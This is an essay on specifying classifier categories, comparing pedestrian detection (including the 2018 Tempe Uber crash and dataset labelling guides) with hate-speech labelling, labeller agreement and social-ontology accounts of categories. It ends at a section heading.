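# Physical and social categories in classifier specification: pedestrians compared with hate speech

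## What must a classifier's specification settle?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A car's perception software may contain one that takes a camera image and returns "yes" if the image shows a pedestrian and "no" if it does not. A social network may run one that takes a post and returns "yes" if the post is hate speech. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) writes the pedestrian classifier as a function from an array of pixels to the set {yes, no}, and the hate-speech classifier can be written the same way, with a string of text in place of the pixels. Developers produce such a function by collecting examples, having people sort them, and training the program to reproduce the sorting. If what the program should do is written down anywhere, it is in a specification. The core of the specification is a class definition, which states what belongs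 to the class and what does not.

Pedestrians and hate speech seem to differ in how much they depend on social norms. A person could cross a road on foot in a society with no traffic law and no word for pedestrians, whereas a post counts as hate speech only where a community has norms about how people may speak of one another. Engineers who work on safe perception for cars have methods for specifying what a detector must find. Developers of language models now need to define harm categories, the classes of text or conduct that a model should flag. Whether the engineers' methods carry over depends on whether specifying a harm category is the same problem with more noise or a different problem.

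### Two cases

The camera case is a frame that shows a person pushing a bicycle across a road. On March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an automated test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was doing this at night. The NTSB, the United States agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software classified her. The software could label a detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. It then switched between vehicle and "other" several times before changing to bicycle, back to "other", and back to bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her tracking history, so it mostly predicted that she would stay where she was. The labeling was one of several failures. The designers had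 also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, and the operator in the driver's seat was looking down at a phone.

The text case is a made-up post that describes migrants, as a group, as an infestation. It names nobody and threatens nobody.

### Labellers, guides and agreement

Both classifiers depend on labellers (also called annotators), who assign items to classes so that developers can train and test the program. Labellers follow a labelling guide, which turns the class definition into instructions, with examples and rulings on awkward items. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) defines the classes used to label a collection of street images. Its class "person" covers all humans who "would primarily rely on their legs to move if necessary", explicitly including people pushing a bicycle. Someone standing beside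 a bicycle also counts as a "person" if both legs are on the same side of it. Cyclists, skateboarders and people in wheelchairs go into a separate class, "rider".

The labels from this work are the ground truth, the answers against which developers score the program. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, describes ground truth as something people create by annotating raw data, although the name suggests something they find in the world.

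A frame can be hard to label because the figure in it is too dark or too far away to make out, and Cordts and colleagues have a leftover class for such areas. A labeller may also see an item clearly and still not know the answer because the definition doesn't settle it. A better camera would not help with these borderline cases. The Cityscapes definition settles the case of the woman with the bicycle, but she is closer to borderline under the guide for *Mixed Signals* (2025), a collection of laser-scan data, which defines pedestrians as "individuals traveling on foot". She fits that wording, but the guide has a ruling only for strollers (one box around the stroller and the person together), not for bicycles, and its table of edge cases contains no worked examples. Text has borderline cases too, such as a post by a migrant who repeats the word "infestation" to describe an insult she received.

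Developers check labellers against one another. The simplest figure is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and it flatters them whenever one answer is much commoner than the other. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers read the same 100 posts and each flags 11 as hate speech. Both flag the same 6 posts, each flags 5 that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 84. They agree on 90 posts, so observed agreement is 0.90. If each had flagged 11 posts at random, they would still have agreed on about 80, nearly always because both passed the post (0.11 × 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.89 ≈ 0.80). Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the labellers reached, which here is (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better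 than chance.

An agreement score depends on the particular labellers as well as the category. When three people labelled a lexicon of offensive terms for *Identifying Offensive Expressions of Opinion in Context* (2021), the three pairs had agreement scores of 0.60, 0.72 and 0.87 on the same material. Scores vary even more across studies. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) compares one hate-speech dataset with a kappa of 0.982 to another with 0.19 (measured with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two labellers), and notes that complex labelling schemes typically score lower than a plain yes or no. A low score may therefore result from the scheme, the labellers or the category, and the cause cannot be identified from the score alone.

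*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) points out that agreement scores such as kappa, like tests against a set of "gold" answers, assume that each item has a single correct answer. That assumption looks safe for the woman in Tempe, but whether it holds for the post about migrants is part of the dispute.

### From a broad idea to a label

A framework from the social sciences helps to locate the dispute. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt it from work by Adcock and Collier, published in a political science journal in 2001. They have generative AI in mind, though they note that the framework also fits other machine-learning systems. It has four levels:

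- The background concept is the whole spread of meanings that people attach to an idea.
- The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to things that an observer can detect.
- The measurement instruments are the means of applying that definition: labelling guides, trained classifiers, scoring rules.
- The measurements are the labels or scores that come out.

Systematisation turns the background concept into an explicit definition, operationalisation turns the definition into instruments, and application uses the instruments to produce measurements. Wallach and colleagues use the term "interrogation" for the further process of checking whether the instruments and their results are valid.

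For the post about migrants, the background concept is the wide range of things people mean by hate speech. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024) includes a dictionary's "speech expressing hatred of a particular group of people" and a longer, more legal definition that mentions incitement, degradation and protected groups. A labeller using the dictionary definition has to find hatred in the post, while one using the legal definition may have to know whether migrants are a protected group.

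Wallach and colleagues show how much a definition has to settle for a related concept, text that demeans social groups. They choose which groups to consider. They take a general definition from earlier research, then look in linguistics and social psychology for observable patterns that mark such text, for example equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. They define an indicator for each pattern, a variable that counts how often it occurs, and add the counts to get the amount of demeaning text. The groups in their illustration are women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, so the infestation post, which is about migrants, scores zero however many of the patterns it contains.

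The next step is to build the instrument, which means choosing sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers as labellers, writing a guide with examples and counterexamples, training the labellers and running pilots. The labellers then apply the guide to a set of posts to produce the measurements.

The camera case goes through the same levels. Its background concept is people on foot in traffic, as drivers, lawyers and engineers speak of them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which gives instructions for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, requires developers to translate the idea of identifying a pedestrian into something meaningful for the model. Its example is a rule that every box the model draws may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. It also warns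 of a "semantic gap" between what developers intend and what they manage to write down, and says that a complete set of requirements for an open environment is very hard to formalise. So moving from a broad idea to an explicit definition is difficult in perception too. Czarnecki and Salay (2019) make a similar division in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*. Their concept specification lists what the system must perceive, such as a pedestrian's pose, extent and activity, along with conditions that affect perception, such as clothing and occlusion, and their performance specification sets how far away, how surely and how quickly the system must perceive it.

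A specification also has to fix where the definition applies. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) describe every measurement task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Uber's engineers defined a population of sorts when they allowed automated driving only on mapped routes, at up to 45 miles an hour and outside heavy rain and snow, though they set no limit on lighting. For the post, the population would be defined by a network, a language and a period. Wallach and colleagues insist that an instrument well supported by evidence in one context must be checked again in the next, and this requirement applies to physical categories as well as to harm.

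### Two questions that come apart

The levels are mainly useful for separating the question of whether a definition is right from the question of whether people and programs apply it correctly. Wallach and colleagues call arguments over the first question conceptual debates and arguments over the second operational debates. In their worked example, a member of one of the chosen groups might object that the list of patterns omits slurs, or the habit of calling people with disabilities "inspirational". That objection would hold even if every labeller followed the guide exactly. An auditor might instead find a bug that drops one indicator from the sum, which would not affect the definition.

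Both sorts of complaint arise with street scenes. The labelling firm Scale AI has a class called "Pedestrian with Object", which includes people pushing bicycles and people on skateboards. Cordts and colleagues count skateboarders as riders. A photograph of a skateboarder cannot settle which classification is right, because both sides agree about everything visible in it. The *Mixed Signals* guide has an operational fault, which exists wherever mopeds ought to go. Its published definitions group mopeds with motorcycles, but its instructions to labellers group them with Segways, under portable personal vehicles.

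The error in the Tempe crash could have come from the definition of a pedestrian or from how the software applied it. If the guide for Uber's training data counted people pushing bicycles as pedestrians, the software misapplied a sound definition. If the guide left them out or counted them as bicyclists, the definition was at fault, and more training on the same labels would have reinforced the error. Uber later reported that a September 2018 version of the software, in a simulation of the crash, classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, which is consistent with either explanation.

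Agreement between labellers bears mainly on the operational question. *Hate Speech Detection in Roman Urdu* (2021) reports a kappa of 0.872 on the split between hostile and neutral tweets, after several rounds of rewriting the guide to raise agreement. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.821 over 10,193 tweets, with a shared guide and cultural training for the labellers. These figures show that people can learn to apply a rule for hostile speech consistently. They are weak evidence that the rule is a good one, because two people with the same bad rule will also agree. Rewriting a guide to raise agreement can also change the category without anyone having argued for the change. For example, removing a clause that labellers disagree about raises kappa but also drops some posts from the category.

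Many developers never separate these questions. Wallach and colleagues describe two tests of stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, that were built directly from a loose definition. The crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype. When such labellers disagree, nobody can tell whether they read a sentence differently or meant different things by "stereotype".

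### Three possible answers

To make the question precise, we can ask of each step, from systematisation to application, what would show an answer at that step to be mistaken. We call this the step's standard of success. Neither Wallach and colleagues nor the perception engineers propose this test or compare pedestrians with hate speech.

On the "harder version" view, both tasks have the same steps and the same standard at each, and harm categories merely bring more error and take more effort. A kappa of 0.19 would then reflect annotators' difficulty in seeing the right label, and clearer guides, better training and more context would be expected to keep improving agreement, given enough effort.

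On the "different kind" view, at least one step has a different standard for hate speech than for pedestrians, or no standard at all. Systematisation may be one such step. An engineer can defend a definition of "pedestrian" by what a car needs to know to avoid hitting people, and Czarnecki and Salay would derive the tolerable uncertainty from the risk of a crash. Wallach and colleagues, writing about abstract concepts, concede that there is no definitive answer to how valid is valid enough, though they want stricter evidence where the stakes are high. Labelling may be another such step. If a post is hate speech only because people treat it as hate speech, a labeller may have nothing to be mistaken about.

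A third answer is that there is an important distinction between kinds of category, but it is not the one between perception and harm. One of Wallach and colleagues' own examples, regurgitation, points this way. A language model regurgitates when it repeats its training data word for word or nearly so. Whether two strings match is a plain fact, yet people dispute whether a match of 30 tokens (the word fragments in which a model handles text) is enough or 50 are needed, and whether a translation counts. If a category can rest on plain facts and still be contested, then contested definitions are not unique to social categories, and some harm categories may belong in the same group as pedestrians.

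A difference in kappa between street scenes and hate speech would not decide among these answers, since all three are compatible with one. The test also requires judgement, because its result depends on how closely the standards are described. Every step has the same standard in both tasks if the description is loose enough ("the definition should serve its purpose"), and no two tasks share any standard if it is detailed enough. Asking what would count as a mistake keeps the description at a useful level of detail, but people can still disagree about whether two mistakes are of the same sort. The test also requires the pedestrian task to have a clear standard at every step, and the skateboarder is a reason to check this before using that task as the basis for comparison.

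## Is "pedestrian" a physical kind?

A physical kind is a class whose instances exist, and have the features that define them, whether or not anyone has norms about them. Much of the apparent contrast between pedestrians and hate speech depends on "pedestrian" being a physical kind. That can mean either that the people exist independently of labellers or that the boundary of the class does. The first claim is hard to deny, since the woman in Tempe would have been on North Mill Avenue that night even if nobody had ever labelled a photograph. But her case does not settle where the boundary lies, including whether someone pushing a bicycle, as she was, belongs with walkers or with cyclists.

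### Writing the boundary down

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki tried to state part of the boundary as rules because the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, assumes that engineers begin with a complete specification and check each stage of the design against it. They estimated that about half of the standard's verification and testing methods become unusable when a component has no specification, even if engineers can read its inner workings. In their view, a training set cannot replace a specification because it covers a finite number of cases and may not represent the rest.

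For a classifier F that answers yes or no to an image I, they use two sorts of condition:

- A sufficient condition guarantees membership: if I meets it, then F(I) = yes.
- A necessary condition is one that every member meets: if F(I) = yes, then I meets it.

Under Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition, an object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing. Their necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. A whole standing body in an image therefore definitely counts as a pedestrian, and an object 8 feet tall or more definitely does not. The conditions leave all other cases open, including dogs, litter bins, cyclists and people half hidden by parked cars. They call such a set of constraints a partial specification and rely on examples for the rest.

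Salay and Czarnecki's example of a person in the open region is someone in a wheelchair who lacks an arm and whose head is hidden behind another object. This example shows that a complete standing body is not necessary for being a pedestrian. It does not show that such a body is insufficient, because the person lacks one. A shop-window mannequin is a harder case for sufficiency, since it stands and has all its limbs but is not a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki allow for exceptions by claiming only that their conditions hold with high likelihood. They also suggest using context to require that a pedestrian is not in a shop window and is within some number of metres of the road.

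The shop-window rule helps a program avoid a mistake, since a mannequin is not a person however the guide defines the class. The distance rule, by contrast, depends on where an engineer sets the limit. If the limit is 20 metres, someone who walks from 20 metres away to 21 leaves the class, though nothing about them has changed except the distance.

Even the sufficient condition is hard to apply. Salay and Czarnecki translate it into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. Their formula describes two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, with the parts connected. (The printed formula omits the standing posture, and its clause about connection omits the head, so a formal version can differ from the sentence it translates.) To check pixels against the formula, a program must know which pixels form a leg, but like "pedestrian",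 "leg" and the other terms lack complete definitions. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

They suggest replacing the formula with something closer to the image, such as a wire-frame model of a body. One such method, the Deformable Part Model, has worked for detecting pedestrians. It starts from a rough model and learns the rest from examples, so the definition still depends on examples that someone has sorted.

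The grounding problem is not evidence that "pedestrian" is a social category, because whether a limb is a leg does not depend on anyone's norms. It does show that a class can be independent of norms and still be hard to define with a written rule. The difficulty of writing rules for hate speech is therefore not enough to prove that it is a different sort of class.

### Where dataset builders drew the line

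People who build a dataset have to decide how to treat every figure in every frame, including the borderline cases. Labellers for nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, sorted objects into 23 classes, which were then reduced to ten for a public test of detection software. According to the supplementary material to *nuScenes*, adults, children, construction workers and police officers all become "pedestrian". Wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices become "void", so they have no class in the test.

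The builders say they merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. They dropped the wheelchair user class because it was small, without anyone having to decide that a wheelchair user is not a pedestrian. They could have merged it with "pedestrian", as they did with police officers. As a result, detection software can miss every wheelchair user in the recordings without lowering its score.

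A threshold of this kind works against people who seldom appear in the recordings. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues had labellers record the age, sex, skin tone and means of transport of more than 90,000 people in six widely used datasets, including a sister collection of nuScenes. Children, wheelchair users and users of personal mobility vehicles were extremely rare. Rare groups are already harder for a program to learn, and a minimum count can also remove them from the definition.

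Dataset builders can also classify the people in the same photographs in different ways. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe how the CityPersons dataset adds new labels to a subset of the Cityscapes images. Cityscapes sorts people into "person" and "rider", whereas CityPersons has pedestrians, riders, sitting persons and a leftover group for unusual postures. Someone sitting on a bench is a "person" in Cityscapes and a "sitting person" in CityPersons.

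*Mixed Signals* defines pedestrians as people "traveling on foot" and adds only that this includes walking and running. Wheelchair users do not fit this definition, and the class for portable personal vehicles lists electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways but not wheelchairs. The instructions have two general rules for unclear objects, one to leave them unlabelled and the other to put them in an "unsure" category. Unlike in nuScenes, a baby in a stroller shares a box with the parent, and the two count as one pedestrian.

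None of these builders made a factual mistake about wheelchairs or strollers, and neither Scale AI nor the builders of Cityscapes made one about skateboarders.

### Two failures in Tempe

The Tempe crash shows why such decisions matter. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists each label that Uber's software gave the woman alongside the path it predicted for her.

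| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | stationary or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
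| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The labels mattered because the software used them to predict where things would go. It combined an object's recorded movements with the typical goal for its label, if it had one. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of following the lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal either, but the software could still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed, as long as it kept labelling the person a pedestrian.

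The software therefore failed in two ways. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would enter the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The failures are connected, because each change of label erased the record of her movements, but the label changes don't fully explain the wrong predictions. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had held long enough for the software to use some of that record, and it still predicted that she would travel along the road she was crossing. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. This improves the prediction but doesn't change how any class is defined.

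Fortune (2019) reported that Uber also told the NTSB its revised software recognised her in simulation and would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The figure is Uber's own, and because the revision changed several things at once, it does not show how much a correct label alone would have achieved. The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software's labels, as the probable cause of the crash.

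According to the NTSB, Uber's software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the software was not designed to allow for jaywalking pedestrians. This makes sense as an explanation of the path the software predicted for her, but it is a strange explanation of the missing label, because a crosswalk changes a walker's legal position and not her body. If the explanation holds for the label too, the class in the software was closer to "person on foot where people on foot are supposed to be", and a class whose definition mentions only bodies can acquire a norm when it is implemented.

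The assumption did not fit this road. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away in one direction and 2,700 feet in the other. This stretch has no sidewalk, yet the city counted 66 pedestrians there in one day in June 2018. A nearby concert probably raised the number. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

Traffic law classifies the same people for another reason, to assign duties among road users. The NTSB found that the woman's crossing violated Arizona statutes, and its investigators treated her as a pedestrian even though she had a bicycle at her side. Legislators writing crosswalk rules have reason to group wheelchair users with people on foot because both need to cross at the same places, while an engineer training software on outlines has some reason to separate them because they look different.

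### What a label can still get wrong

A label can be false even when people choose the category's boundary, as the Tempe timeline illustrates. "Bicycle" is the wrong label under the Cityscapes definition, but a guide that grouped everyone who has a bicycle with cyclists would permit it. "Vehicle", in software that had a separate label for bicycles, was wrong under any of these definitions. The prediction that the woman was stationary was also false under every definition, since she was walking across the road. Her position, her speed and the fact that she was a person and not a car do not depend on who labels her. The chosen boundary determines which of these facts make a label correct.

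The choice of boundary is also open to criticism. "Pedestrian" may be best understood as a class whose boundary is better or worse only for a particular use. Excluding wheelchair users suits a test that needs large classes, but it is a bad choice for a car that must avoid hitting people. The reasons are partly physical, since a wheelchair user is about as easy to injure as someone walking and may cross in the same places.

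Whether a car needs the class "pedestrian" at all also depends on the use. Salay and Czarnecki point out that "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" has no complete specification, whereas engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" precisely and program it without machine learning. Software that finds every obstacle also finds every pedestrian. They think detecting obstacles is enough if the aim is to avoid pedestrians, but not if the car must choose which of two obstacles to hit.

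The Uber crash in Tempe suggests that avoiding a collision sometimes requires predicting how an object will move as well as detecting it. A car at 45 miles an hour covers 10 metres in half a second, so it has to predict movement. Uber's software registered an object partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, but it treated the object as stationary and planned to steer around it. The software predicted how an object would move from the class it had assigned to that object.

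A single car may therefore need several boundaries for "pedestrian". Anything solid in the lane counts for emergency braking. Someone on an electric scooter belongs with cyclists for predicting movement, but with walkers and wheelchair users for choosing between two unavoidable collisions, because all of them are people. The last use involves a moral judgement about whose safety matters most. That judgement determines which physical difference is relevant, but the people on the road would exist without it.

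This defence of "pedestrian" works best when someone has fixed the purpose and told the labellers what it is. Interviews with people in the industry suggest that this often doesn't happen. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research institutes about the instructions given to labellers of driving data. Their example of a vague definition is uncertainty over whether a construction worker is a pedestrian, a question the nuScenes builders had answered in a table. They also report that agreement on edge cases is hard to measure because such cases lack a definitive ground truth.

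*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), by an overlapping team, has a matching list of participants, so the two papers are best treated as one body of evidence. One participant recalled that the guidelines did not specify which pedestrians were "relevant", and labellers interpreted the word differently. Another reported that labellers said they could do better if they knew what the data was for. A third had used a class list from the United States that did not include trams.

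The paper lists the misclassification of pedestrians on scooters among typical labelling errors, yet one of its interviewees describes the pedestrian on a scooter as an ambiguity that the project had not resolved. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a label for a scooter rider can be an error once a guide has a rule about scooters. Until then, the labeller is guessing what the client wants. Salay and Czarnecki write that all humans are experts at recognising pedestrians. This is plausible as a claim about seeing people, but it does not extend to knowing which people count as pedestrians in a particular project.

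Even a known purpose may not determine a rule for labellers. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies. The practitioners said they could often work out how accurate a system needed to be from what the car had to do, but found it harder to turn this into requirements for the data and its labels. Interviews cannot show how often these problems arise or how much harm they do.

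### Road classes that rest on norms

Some classes in the same street scenes are not physical kinds. A painted plate is a traffic sign because an authority put it up to regulate drivers, and a person is a police officer by appointment. The nuScenes test counts police officers as pedestrians, which makes sense for avoiding collisions but discards the status that gives an officer's hand signals authority over traffic.

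Maps for automated cars contain many classes that depend partly on permission. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) lists drivable areas, lanes, pedestrian crossings, stop lines and walkways among the layers of the nuScenes maps. A walkway may be flat and firm enough for a car, but it is separate from the drivable area partly because cars are not allowed to drive on it.

The median in Tempe shows that a place can look meant for walking even where crossing is prohibited. At the time of the crash, it had an X-shaped strip of red brick that looked like a path, along with four signs that prohibited crossing. The city later replaced the brick with rocks and added more signs, so that the median's appearance matched the rule.

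Norm-based classes have borderline cases too. Habibullah and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who described labellers having to mark whether another vehicle was in the car's own lane. It was unclear which lane was the car's own during a lane change, and which lines were valid where there were double lines.

Labellers can mostly apply these classes very precisely, though. Fong and colleagues report that experts drew the nuScenes maps over images in which a pixel covers 10 centimetres, and that quality checks allowed an error of one pixel. Such precision would be impossible if the location of a stop line were a matter of opinion. The line exists only because of traffic rules, but once a city has painted it, a labeller can put it in the wrong place, and a second labeller or a visit to the junction can reveal the error.

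A class can therefore be socially constituted and still have members that don't depend on the labeller. This rules out treating hate speech as a special case on the grounds that labellers can't be wrong about a category that depends on norms. But a public authority puts a stop line in place, and anyone can inspect the paint. It is not obvious that the post about migrants has an equivalent of either.

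## What makes hate speech a social category, and can a labeller be wrong about it?

Whether a labeller can misjudge the post about migrants depends on how a class can depend on society, and on which people it depends. Social ontology, the study of the nature of the social world, offers several accounts. Philosophers developed them mainly for cases such as money, marriage and baseball, so they need some adapting to apply to harm categories. In an overview of the field, Epstein separates theories of how people construct social things from theories of what those things are like once constructed. Labellers mostly face the second sort of question, much as a shopkeeper can recognise a banknote without knowing how money came to exist.

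### Money and "counts as"

In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) observes that a piece of paper is money only because people believe it is, yet it is a fact, not just his opinion, that the paper in his pocket is a five-dollar bill. He calls facts like this institutional facts because they could not exist without human institutions. Brute facts, such as the presence of snow near the summit of Mount Everest, need no institution and hold whatever anyone believes. The sun would be just as far away if nobody had invented miles, although people need a language and a unit to state the distance.

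Rules make institutional facts possible. Some rules, such as keeping to the right when driving, only regulate what people could do anyway. Searle calls the rules of chess constitutive because nobody could play chess without them. Constitutive rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". In his example, a bill issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C).

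He solves the puzzle by separating two senses of "objective". The ontological sense describes how a thing exists. A mountain is objective because it exists whether or not anyone perceives it, and a pain is subjective because it exists only while someone feels it. The epistemic sense describes judgements. "Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam during the year 1632" is objective, whereas the truth of "Rembrandt is a better artist than Rubens" depends on the attitudes of the people making and hearing the judgement. A judgement can be objective even when it is about something subjective, as with "I now have a pain in my lower back". Similarly, money depends on people's attitudes, but a claim that a given note is money can be objectively true.

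The infestation post fits Searle's formula if a platform has a suitable rule. Suppose a network's policy (C) counts a post equating a protected group with vermin (X) as hate speech (Y), and lists migrants as a protected group. A labeller who approves the infestation post then makes the same sort of mistake as a shopkeeper who mistakes a Canadian dollar for an American one. The status exists only because the company created it, but the labeller did not create it and can be wrong about which posts have it.

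Some things that depend on observers don't allow such a clear mistake. Searle gives two examples of observer-relative facts: that a stone is a paperweight and that the moon is beautiful tonight. The first is epistemically objective, because anyone can find out that people use the stone to hold down paper, while the second is a matter of taste. He adds that epistemic objectivity comes in degrees.

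A definition of hate speech can combine questions that labellers can get wrong with matters of personal judgement. Whether a sentence equates a group with vermin is closer to the first kind, and whether it is vile is closer to the second. Asking labellers whether a post is "offensive", without saying to whom, also leaves them to make a personal judgement. If the guide instead says "offensive to most migrants in this country who would read it", the question becomes a factual one about other people's reactions. Labellers may find it much harder to answer, but they can now get it wrong.

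Searle's formula also needs an X, some item to which people attach the status. Searle had said that blips on a computer disk can have the status of money. Smith objected, in *Smith on Searle and Searle's Reply*, that a blip seems only to represent money, in which case some money has no physical object to carry its status. Harassment raises a similar problem. Twenty messages that each read "saw you at the station today" may amount to harassment even though no single message does. A labeller who sees one message and passes it has read it correctly, but the developers have given the labeller the wrong item to judge.

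### Categories that nobody has to recognise

Money could not exist in a society where nobody had the idea of money. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, points out that this isn't true of everything social. A population can be bigoted without anyone, inside or outside it, believing that it is, because bigotry requires beliefs about other groups but not about bigotry itself.

Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, turns this observation into two questions. Does the kind exist only if people have attitudes towards that kind? And does each instance exist only if people take it to be an instance? Three combinations of answers give him three sorts of social kind:

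| Sort of kind | Must people have an idea of the kind? | Must they recognise each instance? |
|---|---|---|
| Racism, recession | no | no |
| Money, war | yes | no |
| Permanent resident, prime minister | yes | yes |

Khalidi reports that Searle later accepted that recessions can exist without anyone recognising them, though he treated them as by-products of things like money that do need recognition. Searle did not accept the same point about racism. He argued that racists assign a status to people, and that a status cannot exist unless someone represents it. Khalidi answers that this shows only that racists must have an idea of race. They need no idea of racism, and may deny being racist.

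His answer also applies to hate speech in the broad sense of speech that degrades a group. The writer of the infestation post must think of migrants as a group, and readers must do the same to understand it, but none of them needs the concept of hate speech. On this view, a historian can find hate speech in a pamphlet written before there was a word for it.

Whether a historian can correctly call an old pamphlet hate speech depends on the definition. If hate speech is an attack on a group, the pamphlet qualifies, just as old racism counts as racism. If the group must be protected by statute, the pamphlet can't qualify where there was no such statute. Calling it hate speech would then be an anachronism, like calling Pericles the prime minister of Athens, which Khalidi thinks is only figurative because Athens had no such office.

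Under definitions that mention protected groups, hate speech is therefore a category like money. Some legislature or company must have had the category in mind, but an instance can count without anyone noticing it. Khalidi repeats Searle's example of a ten-dollar bill that falls from the printing press into a crack in the floorboards and is money although nobody ever thinks about it. Similarly, a post that nobody reads can break a platform's rules.

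"Removed for hate speech" is yet another kind of category. It resembles permanent residence, because a post has that status only after somebody with authority has made a decision about that particular post. Much confusion about whether labellers can be wrong comes from using "hate speech" for the attack, the breach of a rule and the official decision.

Suppose a labelling guide defines harassment as repeated contact that the recipient does not want. Whether the contact is unwanted depends entirely on the recipient's mind, so it is subjective in Searle's ontological sense. It is still a fact, like the back pain in his example, and a labeller can get it wrong, for instance by flagging two friends who trade insults for fun. A labeller who understands every word can still make this error, because the text does not show whether the recipient wants the contact. Contact can also meet this definition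 when the recipient has no concept of harassment.

Khalidi also thinks that everyone involved in an event can be wrong about what it is. Searle imagined a cocktail party in Paris with a higher casualty rate than the Battle of Austerlitz, and held that it is still a party and not a war, because an event is a war only if people think it is one. Khalidi replies that a bystander or a sociologist could correctly call the event a brawl even if all the guests insisted that it was a party. Kinds such as war depend partly on causal features, such as the number of troops and the length of the fighting, which participants can overlook or deny.

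If harassment is similar, forum members who call their treatment of a newcomer banter could be wrong. The number of messages, the newcomer's requests that they stop and the newcomer's eventual departure are all evidence against this description. An outsider hired to label the exchange may judge it more accurately than the people in it.

### Dependence on society and dependence on the labeller

A labeller can be wrong about whether a post is hate speech, even though posts are hate speech only because of people's attitudes. The attitudes that matter are those of a community, and one labeller's attitude is not enough to make a post hate speech. Similarly, the dollar depends on the beliefs of the people who use it, but most of them could not turn a bus ticket into money by believing that it was money.

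Thomasson makes this reply precise by arguing that discovery is relative to a group. Members of a group can make real discoveries about a kind only if the kind does not depend on their own beliefs about its nature. It may still depend on other people's beliefs. A visitor can investigate another country's currency or marriage customs and get them badly wrong, even though the locals' acceptance sustains both.

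A fact is labeller-independent if it does not change with the labeller's judgement. Facts about pedestrians' bodies are labeller-independent, and so are many facts about what a community accepts, what a policy prohibits or what a target wanted. In a passage included in *Real Kinds in Real Time*, the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon makes a related point about male power. She writes that women know the male world is real because it "hits them in the face", and that they cannot think it out of existence.

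Thomasson also states a principle that shows where a labeller's errors can occur. It covers cases where people give an existing thing an institutional status. A thing belongs to such a kind, K, exactly when two things hold:

- The community accepts some set of conditions, C, such that anything meeting C is K.
- The thing meets C.

A labeller can be wrong about which conditions the community accepts for hate speech, or about whether a post meets them. The community as a whole is partly protected against the first error, because its acceptance makes those conditions the right ones, but an individual labeller gets little of this protection.

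Several facts of this sort apply to the post about migrants, and each depends on different people. If a parliament took migrants off its list of protected groups, the post might stop being an offence in that country, but it would still describe people as an infestation. If the platform rewrote its policy, the post might be allowed there but remain an offence in law. If readers gradually came to understand "infestation" differently, the post could convey something else without any change in law or policy. A labeller's change of mind would not alter any of these facts.

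This defence of labeller-independence is weaker when the labellers are the relevant community. If three friends run a forum, write its rules, moderate the posts and label the training data, they may be able to misread a post but have little else to be wrong about. The defence is also weaker when the community is divided. Thomasson's principle requires collective acceptance of some set of conditions, so if half the public accepts one set and half another, a post that meets only one set has no settled status in the community as a whole. A labeller can still be right or wrong relative to either half, or to a written definition. Whether hate speech is this contested is a separate question from whether it is social, since money is social and people seldom argue about which notes are money.

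### When an official's call settles the matter

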